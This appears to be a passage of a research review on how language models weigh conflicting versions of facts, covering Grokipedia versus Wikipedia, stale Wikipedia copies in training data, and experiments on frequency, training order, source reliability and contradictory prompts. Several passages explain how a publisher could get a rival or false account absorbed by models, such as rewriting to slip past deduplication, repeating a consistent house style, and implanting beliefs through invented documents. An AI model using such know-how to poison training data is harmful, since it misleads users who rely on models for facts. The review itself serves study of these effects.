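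Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. The average overlap in three-word sequences was 0.37, but individual pairs ranged from 0.005 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The Grokipedia articles fell into two groups, one close to Wikipedia and one far from it.

Only the first group are near-duplicates in the sense used here. A filter that compares wording would probably remove one article from each of those pairs but keep both articles from the rewritten pairs. If so, a publisher who wants a rival account to join the original in a model's training data has a better chance if it rewrites the article thoroughly than if it changes one sentence, as Ruwiki's editors often did.

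Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that articles were more likely to be rewritten if they had many references or if their editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. They counted an article as unaltered if it carried the licence notice. This is only approximately right, because Grok also edits such articles, and Grokipedia publishes a log of those edits.

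### The sources behind the text

A rewritten article may also cite different sources. Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of about 880 frequently discussed websites. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sites rated "generally reliable" received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while sites rated "generally unreliable" received 2.9% and 5.4%. The share of articles citing at least one blacklisted site was 0.6% for Wikipedia and 5.5% for Grokipedia. Part of this last gap must exist because Grokipedia's articles are longer and have nearly twice as many citations, so each article has more chances to cite a blacklisted site.

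Wikipedia conforms better to a list its own editors wrote, as one would expect. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this study independently.) The difference was similar but smaller under a second set of ratings, which other researchers compiled from several expert assessments of news sites. Under those ratings, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's went to sites in the upper part of the scale. Neither set covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

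The study also found 1,050 citations to conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. One supported a sentence about the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, and the user had begun that conversation by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. The article and Grok's answers come from the same family of models, so the footnote only appears to give readers a second source for the claim.

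A later study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), covers a newer version of Grokipedia. It used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations by type of source, drawn from 1,000 heavily revised articles as they stood in September 2026. Academic works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations, 2.7 times their share in Grokipedia. News reports made up 43.5% in Wikipedia and 30.9% in Grokipedia. The share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Some categories are hard to tell apart. On a sample of citations that two models had categorized differently, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time.

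The two studies seem to conflict about scholarship, probably because they counted sources differently. Triedman and Mantzarlis ranked websites and found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each work, so they counted scholarly books that a ranking of websites misses, such as those whose footnotes link to Google Books or to nothing at all. They also studied different articles and a later version of Grokipedia.

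Different sources don't prove that the facts are different, and none of these comparisons checked whether the articles' claims were true. Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that many Grokipedia entries were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that where the two differed, Grokipedia had problems with accuracy and sourcing. The report doesn't give an error rate for either encyclopedia.

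### The same story in a different tone

Hadad and colleagues tried to separate what an article recounts from how it evaluates the people involved. They used software to turn sentences from 395 widely read pages on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories into relations between actors. For example, a sentence in which Senator Mark Kelly credits Donald Trump for a peace deal becomes a supportive link from Kelly to Trump. They then combined the links into a network for each encyclopedia and compared how much support and conflict each actor gave and received.

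The networks were very similar. More than three-quarters of the actors had almost the same balance of support and conflict in both, and the same people were prominent. So Grok's rewriting mostly kept the account of who did what to whom.

The tone changed more. A small language model labelled each sentence in the articles' opening sections for whether it was laudatory and whether it focused on conflict. The two encyclopedias' scores were correlated (0.41 to 0.65), but some pages on US politics were exceptions. Grokipedia's openings on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and Marjorie Taylor Greene had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's. These results fit poorly with the paper's introduction, which describes Grokipedia's language as more conflict-oriented in general. The examples Triedman and Mantzarlis chose from the left show the opposite pattern. Wikipedia's opening on Keir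 Starmer gives the dates he served as Britain's chief prosecutor, and Grokipedia's adds that he "drew criticism for low prosecution rates" in child sexual exploitation cases. The addition may be accurate and contradicts nothing in Wikipedia, so it is a case of emphasis framing.

A few striking pairs can't show whether there is a pattern. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for one in the biographies of 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a language model used as a classifier estimated the probability that "the author of this text supports conservatives", and the same for liberals. The researchers defined an article's lean as the average of the first probability minus the average of the second, then subtracted Wikipedia's lean from Grokipedia's.

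In February, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The Democrats' biographies shifted by only 0.001 on average, because two changes almost cancelled out. The probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.044 and the probability that the author supports liberals rose by 0.043, so the text sounded more partisan in both directions.

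Party turned out to matter less than ideology. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos had a score *x* from voting records in Congress, running roughly from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In the November data, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was about

0.067 + 0.227*x*.

The biographies of strong conservatives moved right and those of strong liberals moved left, so the researchers describe Grokipedia as stretching the spectrum. The stretch is uneven, with the formula giving a shift of 0.18 to the right at *x* = 0.5 but only 0.05 to the left at *x* = −0.5. The formula gives no shift at about −0.3, well to the left of centre. Biographies of Republicans whose races Musk's political action committee had spent money on showed no clear extra shift, so these data are not evidence that Grokipedia favours his candidates in particular.

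It is less certain how much of this is framing. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier can't distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions. In their example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a bill banning abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia reports the same event but begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at 0.000005 for the first sentence and 0.9999996 for the second. The added phrase does describe DeWine's position, but it uses the words his supporters would choose, which is a reason to take the result seriously. A biography with more coverage of conservative policies could also get a higher score without taking a side, and only reading individual sentences could show how often that happened.

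### Language models as judges

Most of these studies use a language model to check biographies for slant because there are too many for people to read, but the model may be slanted too. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tested how much the choice of model affects the ratings. They collected 1,394 pairs of articles on members of governments around the world and had four language models rate each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The prompt defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's policy.

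| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85% | 65% |
| Grok | 34% | 30% |
| Mistral | 21% | 13% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 10% |

All four judges, including Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, found more bias in it than in Wikipedia. But they disagreed widely about how much there was: Claude rated most of Wikipedia's articles as biased, while DeepSeek rated 10% as biased. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is therefore much better supported than any estimate of the percentage of biased articles.

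Even the ranking is weaker evidence than four matching verdicts would suggest, because the judges may share an idea of what neutral prose sounds like. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, almost certainly including Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues cite several studies that place most leading models left of centre. When they repeated the test on 100 pairs without the definition of neutrality, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This shows that the wording of the prompt wasn't responsible, but it doesn't rule out an existing preference in the models. The study didn't include a comparison with human raters, which would help.

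Koch and Posztos partly address this worry with a check that uses no language model. They counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress and found them more often in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's. They found no such increase in biographies of Democrats. The count is a crude measure, but it requires no judgment about neutrality, and its results agree with the classifier's.

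All these studies measure the distance between two encyclopedias, so they can't show which is closer to a fair account. For example, if Grokipedia's Republicans are 0.126 to the right of Wikipedia's, the difference could come from slant in either encyclopedia or both. There is some evidence of slant in both. Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT rights and immigration, while Grokipedia's were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. Ideology explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings for Wikipedia and 22% for Grokipedia. Wikipedia is a convenient comparison point because it is older, better documented and the source of much of the copied text, but nobody has shown that it is neutral.

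### Old versions in training data

Older versions of Wikipedia also compete with the current one. Volunteers revise its articles constantly, other websites copy them at different dates, and web crawlers collect the copies. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) examined how this affected the early open language models. Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, and the researchers asked whether the model's version of Wikipedia dated from then.

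They collected 5,000 of the most-edited articles in monthly versions from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The more probable the model finds the text, the lower the perplexity. The researchers averaged the results for each month and called the month with the lowest value the model's effective cutoff.

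The method worked as hoped for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, counted three times, and perplexity was lowest for that month. But RedPajama's effective cutoff was in mid-2019, nearly four years before the March 2023 copy of Wikipedia that its developers had included.

More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the RedPajama training data came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl can include pages that someone copied from Wikipedia in 2016. Older versions of an article could also appear several times, while the official 2023 copy contained each article once.

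The developers had tried to remove duplicates, but each method left gaps:

- The makers of one corpus, C4, deleted repeated runs of three sentences. Two copies of a page survived because they differed in their spacing.
- The makers of RedPajama removed duplicate paragraphs from its web text, but some documents remained in identical copies.
- The makers of RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excluded wikipedia.org altogether. Copies on other websites remained, and a model that had trained only on RefinedWeb still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

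Deduplication can make a model less current. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, they found an earlier effective cutoff than in the version trained on the original. Deduplication had removed the two extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia, which had outweighed older web text. Developers who want a model to reflect the latest edition of an encyclopedia may do better to repeat that edition deliberately than to remove copies indiscriminately.

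All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and some developers now filter near-duplicates much more heavily, so the particular dates are weak evidence about current models. Perplexity is also an indirect measure. It covers only the first 512 tokens of an article, most of which stay the same from month to month, and averaging it over thousands of articles hides what happened to any single fact. A model that assigns the highest probability to the 2019 wording might still give the 2023 figure when asked for the population.

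## Experiments that train models on conflicting versions

The models in *Dated Data* tended to reflect old versions of Wikipedia, and their training corpora contained more old copies than current ones. This suggests that the number of copies matters, but web pages also differ in many other ways. Researchers can separate these effects more clearly by writing the conflicting versions themselves and controlling how often, in what order and from which source they appear in training.

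### What next-word training predicts

A language model trains by predicting the next token. Its loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a corpus contains the sentence about the Ostrel Dam five times, identical except that three copies have 4,000 villagers and two have 14,000. Let *p* be the share of copies with 4,000, here 0.6, and *q* the probability the model gives to 4,000. If the rest goes to 14,000, the average loss at that point is

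−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve, −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*, and the loss rises on either side. With *p* = 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at *q* = 0.6 but 0.98 at *q* = 0.9, so training pushes an overconfident model back towards 60%. The result is frequency matching, in which the model gives each version a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

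What a user sees also depends on how the software picks words from these probabilities. If it samples from them directly, 60% of the answers will be 4,000. If it always takes the likeliest word, all of them will be. Many systems use a setting between these extremes, the temperature *T*, which changes the probability of 4,000 to

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

At *T* = 0.5 a 60% share becomes 69% of the answers, and at *T* = 0.25 it becomes 84%. A narrow majority in the training data can therefore look like near-certainty.

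Frequency matching is a poor way to weigh evidence. In the earlier example of ten pages with 4,000 and one with 14,000, it gives 4,000 a probability of 0.91. That is too low if the pages are independent, because the evidence for 4,000 is then overwhelming. If nine of the ten are probably copies, it is too high, and the right answer is about 0.64. The formula doesn't depend on where a page came from or whether its claim is true, so it applies to "relocated" and "uprooted" just as it does to the two figures.

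The derivation assumes that the versions appear in otherwise identical contexts. If every page with "uprooted" begins with the name of the villagers' association, the model can learn to predict "uprooted" after that name and "relocated" elsewhere. It will then match each word's frequency within each context, and its answer to a plain question will depend on which pages the question most resembles.

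### Equal and unequal numbers of copies

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested training data that contained one copy of each conflicting version. They wrote encyclopedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that changed little besides the university or employer. They then trained four existing models further on all 3,000 texts and had the models complete sentences about the detail that differed.

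| Model | Probability of first version | Probability of second version | First version's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.434 | 0.414 | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.396 | 0.398 | 50% |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.339 | 0.354 | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.373 | 50% |

On average, the split is within about one percentage point of what frequency matching predicts. But a model with this split still names one university when asked, and which one it names often depends on how the question is phrased. The researchers phrased each question in five ways. In GPT-2 XL, each version was the top answer to at least one phrasing for 49% of the people. In the other models, this was true for about two-thirds of them.

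In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of the model trained on both versions grew more certain from layer to layer at the same rate as those of a model trained on a single version until layer 40. After that, they became less certain, while the other model's predictions continued to grow more certain.

In ordinary training data, nobody controls how often each fact appears. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the model's chance of recalling the fact correctly. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact with more than 1,000 such documents. This is good evidence that models learn frequent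 facts better, but the study didn't count rival versions of each fact, so it can't show that frequency determines which version a model learns.

A model may also learn less from repeated copies than their number suggests. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on one repeated statement could teach it to recite a new fact but not to use it flexibly. Training for eight times as long did not improve its accuracy on questions that required it to apply the fact or combine it with others. Differently worded examples worked better over the same number of training steps. These results come from a single training run, but they suggest that ten near-duplicates teach a model less than ten paraphrases. That gives a publisher who wants to spread a rival account a reason to rewrite it thoroughly, in addition to getting past deduplication filters.

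### When one version is wrong

If models only matched frequencies, they would not favor a true version over a false one that appeared equally often. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the errors were random, such as a wrong number in one step. In another, every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

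The usual score in such experiments is pair accuracy, which is how often the model finds the correct solution more probable than one particular wrong solution. This is misleading when a problem can go wrong in many ways. A model that gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones will win every pairwise comparison, although it gives the truth no more than its share. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program generating the errors could have produced:

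share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrongᵢ)).

Frequency matching gives a share of exactly 50%, however many kinds of error there are.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
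| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct solutions over random errors by nine points more than frequency matching predicts. None of them favoured correct solutions over a consistent false rule. The likely reason is that a model can learn a rule and apply it to any problem, but can only memorize random errors one by one. Krestnikov tried but failed to confirm a version of this idea, in which models favour whatever they can store more compactly.

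The figures below 50% in the table don't show that the models preferred falsehoods. The smallest models spread some probability over wrong solutions that weren't in their training data. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions gave them only 64% of the probability. The false rule's solutions were also slightly shorter than the correct ones, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

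Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the paper, which relied on pair accuracy. The first was that models favour the truth more when the set of errors is more complicated. The main evidence was an experiment with 3.5-million-parameter models that increased the number of false rules. Going from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, but only because the wrong solutions split their probability between two forms. The correct share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The other two claims were that consistent errors fall below chance and that models of every size favour the truth.

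The corrected result held in larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, though the advantage over random errors was smaller. These models assigned correct solutions 54.5% to 56.8% of the probability against random errors, and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. In one unexplained exception, the 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct version 55.6% when a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution.

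Frequency mattered much more than this preference when the false rule was consistent. In the smallest model, a false rule used in 60% of the solutions won 72% of pairwise comparisons, and one used in 80% won 90%. Pairwise comparison is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would favor the majority version in every comparison, so the smallest model followed them only roughly.

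Scattered errors influence the model much less. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would have a correct share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model's share was 36%. The correct solution also beat a single sampled error in 76% of comparisons. A true account can therefore be the most likely single answer even when it is in the minority, provided the false accounts disagree with each other.

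### From false rules to a reframed encyclopedia

Krestnikov ran a similar test on 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia. One set of altered copies replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. The other used a single mapping throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text, then checked which version of 2,000 new paragraphs they assigned a higher probability.

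With random substitutions, the models favoured the original in about 70% of pairs. This does not show a preference for the truth, because a typical paragraph contained eight names, each with many possible replacements, and a model that merely matched frequencies would favour the original in nearly every pair. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from the 70%. With consistent substitutions, each paragraph has only one altered version, so the fair benchmark is 50%. The models favoured the original in 46% to 49% of these pairs, which means that training did not filter out the false mapping. The altered paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer on average, and the test did not correct for this.

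The closest real example is Ruwiki, whose editors moved places in occupied regions from Ukraine to Russia in article after article. That is a consistent substitution, and these results give no reason to expect next-word training to filter it out. But three differences limit how far the comparison goes:

- The false mapping made up half of the training text. Ruwiki's changes compete with Wikipedia, news reports and government documents in many languages, and Krestnikov's results suggest that frequency would count heavily against the smaller side.
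- The mapping replaced names throughout, so few details in the altered text contradicted it. An editor who moves a bay to another country may leave the local history and the names of nearby villages unchanged, and those details could help a model connect the article to the original version. Krestnikov did find that adding cross-checks to the maths problems helped the correct solutions, but only measured this by pair accuracy.
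- A reframed article has no wrong answers to count. If one encyclopedia has "relocated" and another has "uprooted", the correct share is undefined, and the only prediction left is frequency matching.

Probabilities still split across different wordings. Suppose 40% of texts about the dam use "relocated", while the other 60% divide equally between "uprooted", "evicted", "displaced" and "expelled". A model that matches these frequencies gives each of the four stronger verbs a 15% probability, so software that always picks the likeliest word will write "relocated" every time. If the other 60% had all used "uprooted", the software would always write that instead. A publisher with a strict house style therefore has an advantage over a larger number of writers who use their own words.

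### The order of training

Frequency matching assumes that the versions are mixed throughout training. If a model is trained on one version first and the other later, the prediction changes. The simplest case is a model with one adjustable number for the dam, the log-odds *z* that the figure is 4,000, and a small learning rate η. Each copy with 4,000 raises *z* by η(1 − *q*), and each copy with 14,000 lowers it by η*q*. When the copies are well mixed, these changes balance at *q* = *p*, which is frequency matching.

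Now suppose the model first reads only copies with 4,000, and *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.95 after about 21/η copies. It then reads only copies with 14,000, and *q* falls back to 0.5 after about 3.9/η copies. That is fewer than a fifth as many, because updates are largest when the model gives a low probability to the version it is reading. If training continues on 14,000 alone, *q* approaches zero, however many copies of 4,000 came first. The ratio is only an illustration, since real models share their weights among millions of facts and developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. But it shows why results from shuffled text aren't enough to determine what happens when a model reads one edition after another.

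*Fresh in memory*, the earlier example with six successive sets of facts, is the most detailed study of training order so far. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used facts about famous people's lives but replaced the names with random aliases, so the model could not rely on what it already knew. They then asked the model about each alias, recorded its internal activations, and averaged them by training stage. When projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training.

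To find out what the line measures, the researchers repeated one of the earlier stages as a seventh. Its average moved to the most recent end, so the position reflects the latest exposure rather than the first. But extra training on a stage also moved its average in that direction. The position therefore depends on both how recently and how much the model was trained on something, and researchers need to separate these two effects in an experiment on conflicting versions.

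Part of the trace remained after the researchers shuffled all six sets together and trained the model on them for another 30 passes. This training did not reward the model for keeping the sets apart, yet a classifier could still distinguish people from the first and last stages 63% of the time, compared with over 90% before and 50% by chance. In an experiment with two stages, the model also learned to report the stage itself, naming the right one for about 80% of new aliases after extra training on that task.

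A trace of training order doesn't show that a model prefers the latest version, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't claim that models use the trace when answering ordinary questions. They suggest studying contradictory statements from different training stages as future work. To test for a preference, a researcher would have to teach a model that 4,000 villagers moved, later teach it that 14,000 did, and repeat the experiment in the opposite order.

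### Learning which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can lead a language model to give more weight to a source that has been right before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first posted in 2023, they replaced the names of famous people with aliases and wrote definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings with no prior meaning.

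The first stage of training included the definitions and a set of questions with answers. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen", while definitions with the other tag never agreed. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases with the same two tags but no questions. It then answered questions about these people better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Training had changed how much the model absorbed from each source, even though nothing in the second stage showed which source was right.

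The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs with Pythia-2.8B, and it depended on how often the source's tag was right. A tag that was right only half the time made no difference, but when it was right 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. So the model could absorb a false definition from a usually reliable source more readily than a true one from a usually unreliable source.

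The effect also appeared in GPT-Neo, LLaMA2-7B and T5-3B, and weakly in a small model trained from scratch. It was stronger in larger models and nearly disappeared when the model processed all its training data in one batch. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. On some questions, the model did better with definitions whose tag it had never seen than with those whose tag had been reliable, which is harder to explain.

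Later evidence is mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites this study and a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues as showing that models absorb more from reliable sources. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which examines how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant through invented documents, found that making the documents look more credible made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, but it also made many of the documents more generic. Stating the invented facts directly and keeping the documents consistent with the researchers' background description of those facts helped much more.

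These findings can both be right, because the tags in the 2024 experiment had a track record that the model could learn from, whereas the later experiment only changed how trustworthy the documents looked. Appearance may still matter when texts contradict each other. According to the summary by Pham and colleagues, *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models develop a bias towards formal, well-written text with fewer spelling errors. Such a bias would favor both reference works and careful forgeries of them.

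The tag experiment also used a narrow definition of "reliable", under which a source was reliable if its statements helped the model predict other text in the training data. A widely copied source does this whether or not it is accurate. If forty websites repeat an encyclopedia's wrong figure, the encyclopedia will still help the model predict what those sites say. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of this danger, giving conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as examples. Developers can also label sources deliberately, a training method discussed later.

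### Outdated facts in finished models

The experiments described so far used planted versions. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, 2026) looked for the effects of real conflicting versions in four open models trained on ordinary text. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they collected 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a post, such as head of government, chief executive or head coach. They asked each model who held the post, with and without a date, and compared the probabilities it gave the old and new names.

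When the question included no date, every model preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of cases. That is close to chance, and the models probably knew nothing about many of these people. The researchers therefore kept only cases in which the new name was reasonably probable once the question included a date. They then counted as conflicts the cases in which a model preferred the old name without the date and the new name with it. Conflicts ranged from 4.1% of the remaining cases in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 10.3% in Llama-3.1-8B.

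In these cases, starting the question with a date, as in "In 2023:", led the model to prefer the new name 61% to 81% of the time. Asking for the most current, up-to-date fact did so 15% to 42% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the newer fact but favoured the older one.

That conclusion is plausible, but the headline figures make it look stronger than it is. The researchers selected cases in which the models favoured the new name when the question included a date, so it isn't surprising that they often did the same when the date was worded differently. The threshold for keeping a case was also low, at an average probability of about 5% per token. When the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two names, neither dates nor any other intervention consistently led them to produce the new one. It is therefore safer to say that the models can rank the newer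 name first than that they know who holds the post.

The researchers also changed the models' activations directly. Copying one layer's activations from the dated question into the undated one flipped the preference in 72% to 85% of cases. Adding a fixed pattern derived from the effect of the date flipped 29% to 62%, while adding a random pattern of the same size flipped 18% to 31%. The date pattern clearly has a specific effect, but since random changes reversed up to 31% of the preferences, many of those preferences must have been weak.

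Frequency matching would explain much of this. A prime minister who served for ten years is named in many articles, most of which don't mention a successor. The old name is then more common in undated text and the new one in text about recent years, so adding a date changes which frequencies the model matches. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that greater exposure strengthens the older fact, but they did not count how often each name appeared in the training data. They also can't rule out an effect of training order.

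Training text may matter more than model design. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B shared 193 conflict cases, an overlap the researchers associate with similarly recent training data. The two Qwen models, which have the same architecture and training data, shared only 38. But the smaller Qwen model had only 101 conflict cases to share, so this is weak evidence.

### How training teaches a rule for conflicts

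Training also affects how a model handles contradictions in a prompt. Suppose a report on the dam gives 4,000 three times and ends with a correction to 14,000. A model that picks the latest figure will answer 14,000, and so will one that picks the figure that appears least often. Ordinary documents rarely distinguish these two rules, because writers tend to repeat an old value many times before they state the new one once.

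Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built an artificial language in which each document assigns values to items, repeats one item's old value between 3 and 16 times, and then updates it once. The model has to give the item's current value, which is always both the latest and the rarest, so choosing the latest value and choosing the rarest value give the same answer. They trained three models of 26 million parameters in each of 25 settings, which varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the update and the question. All 75 models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

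Liao and Liang swapped the frequencies of the old and new values in test documents to find out which rule a model had learned. They changed all but one of the old values to the new value and left the final update in place, so the new value was still the latest but the old value was now the rarest. If the edit moved a model towards the old value, the model was responding to rarity.

The answer depended heavily on chance. In 13 of the 25 settings, the share of documents in which the edit moved the model towards the old value varied by more than 0.3 between the three runs. In the most extreme setting, the shares were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98. Those three models differed only in their random seed, yet one nearly always responded to rarity and another hardly ever did. Both rules gave the right answer on every training document, so the training data did not favour either one.

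More repetition made a response to rarity more common on average. The mean share rose from 0.48 with three repetitions to 0.96 with twelve, then fell to 0.88 with sixteen. But the statistics of the documents predicted when a model learned to look up the right item much better than they predicted which rule it would use. Learning to do so took an average of between 4,200 and 6,100 training steps with three repetitions, and about 400 with twelve or sixteen. Before that, many models copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. In 32 of the 75 runs, testing at this stage would have suggested that the model favoured repeated values, although it had not yet learned to look up the item.

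These models are tiny, and two rules don't agree perfectly in real text. But the problem applies to larger models wherever the newest version is usually also the least copied. A high score on such documents can't show whether a model understands that a correction replaces an earlier figure. The model might only have learned to prefer the less repeated figure, and it would then choose wrongly once other writers had copied the correction.

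### Frequency against order

The designs differ in what they can show about rival versions:

| Study | Did versions of the same fact conflict? | Did the number of copies vary? | Did the order vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Yes | No, one copy each | No |
| Krestnikov | Yes | Yes | No |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Fresh in memory* | No | Only the amount of training | Yes, between stages |
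| Hossain and colleagues | Yes, in real text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Liao and Liang | Yes, within one document | Yes | No, the right value always came last |

The evidence that frequency matters is fairly strong. Models trained on a mixture of two versions give each one a probability that roughly matches its share of the mixture, and a consistent false version does about as well as a true one with the same number of copies. In these experiments, truth has a small advantage over scattered errors, but only under some conditions. The evidence comes mostly from small models and invented text, and none of these studies trained a model on two framings of the same facts.

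The evidence on training order shows only that models retain a trace of when they learned something. No study here varies both the order and the number of copies of conflicting versions. A direct test could train one group of models on ten copies of the 4,000 figure followed by one of 14,000, a second group on the same copies in the reverse order, and a third on the same copies shuffled. If only frequency matters, all three groups should assign 4,000 a probability of about 0.91. If order matters as the simple calculation suggests, that probability should be lower in the first group and higher in the second.

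## Experiments with contradictory passages in the prompt

Studying contradictions in a prompt costs much less than studying them in a training corpus. Researchers give a finished model two passages that contradict each other, change one feature of the passages, and see whether the answer changes. Most experiments have varied the number of passages that support a version, the source named in a passage, its date, or its position in the prompt.

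Nearly all of these experiments have two weaknesses. Most of the models are small or more than a year old, and they usually have to pick one answer, even when nobody can resolve the conflict and the honest reply would be to report it.

### Repetition and named sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a model's answer depends on who makes a claim and how often the claim appears. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities so that the models could not draw on facts learned in training. They then built 7,440 pairs of tables that differ in a single value, such as a date of birth. They used tables because prose style could sway a model, and fictional sources because a real newspaper's reputation could also affect the answers.

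Each model saw both tables and answered a question about the disputed value by choosing A or B. The researchers read off the probability of each letter, first without any sources (*C*) and then with a source named above each table (*C′*). They defined the source preference as

*P*(A | *C′*) − *P*(A | *C*).

Suppose a model gives 4,000 a probability of 0.55 when it sees the two dam figures without sources. If that probability rises to 0.70 when the prompt attributes 4,000 to a government agency and 14,000 to a social media user, the source preference is 0.15 in favour of the agency. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the number itself. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position.

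All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both tables had sources, 11 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put governments first. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had an advantage. The sources were invented and had no track record, so the ranking reflects what the models had learned about such sources in general.

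The researchers then set a government agency against social media users and strengthened the social media side in three ways:

| Support for the social media version | Average shift towards it | New source? |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.90 points | Yes |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.17 points | Yes |
| One account, with its table printed twice | 30.04 points | No |

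A second copy of the table shifted the models by about 30 points whether or not it came from a new account, while a new account without a second copy shifted them by about 6. Every model ended up favouring the social media version in the first and third designs, but kept favouring the government version in the second. This is almost the reverse of how a reader who weighed evidence would respond. That reader would treat the first two designs alike, because both have two accounts supporting the same value, and would not shift at all in the third, because printing a table twice adds no evidence.

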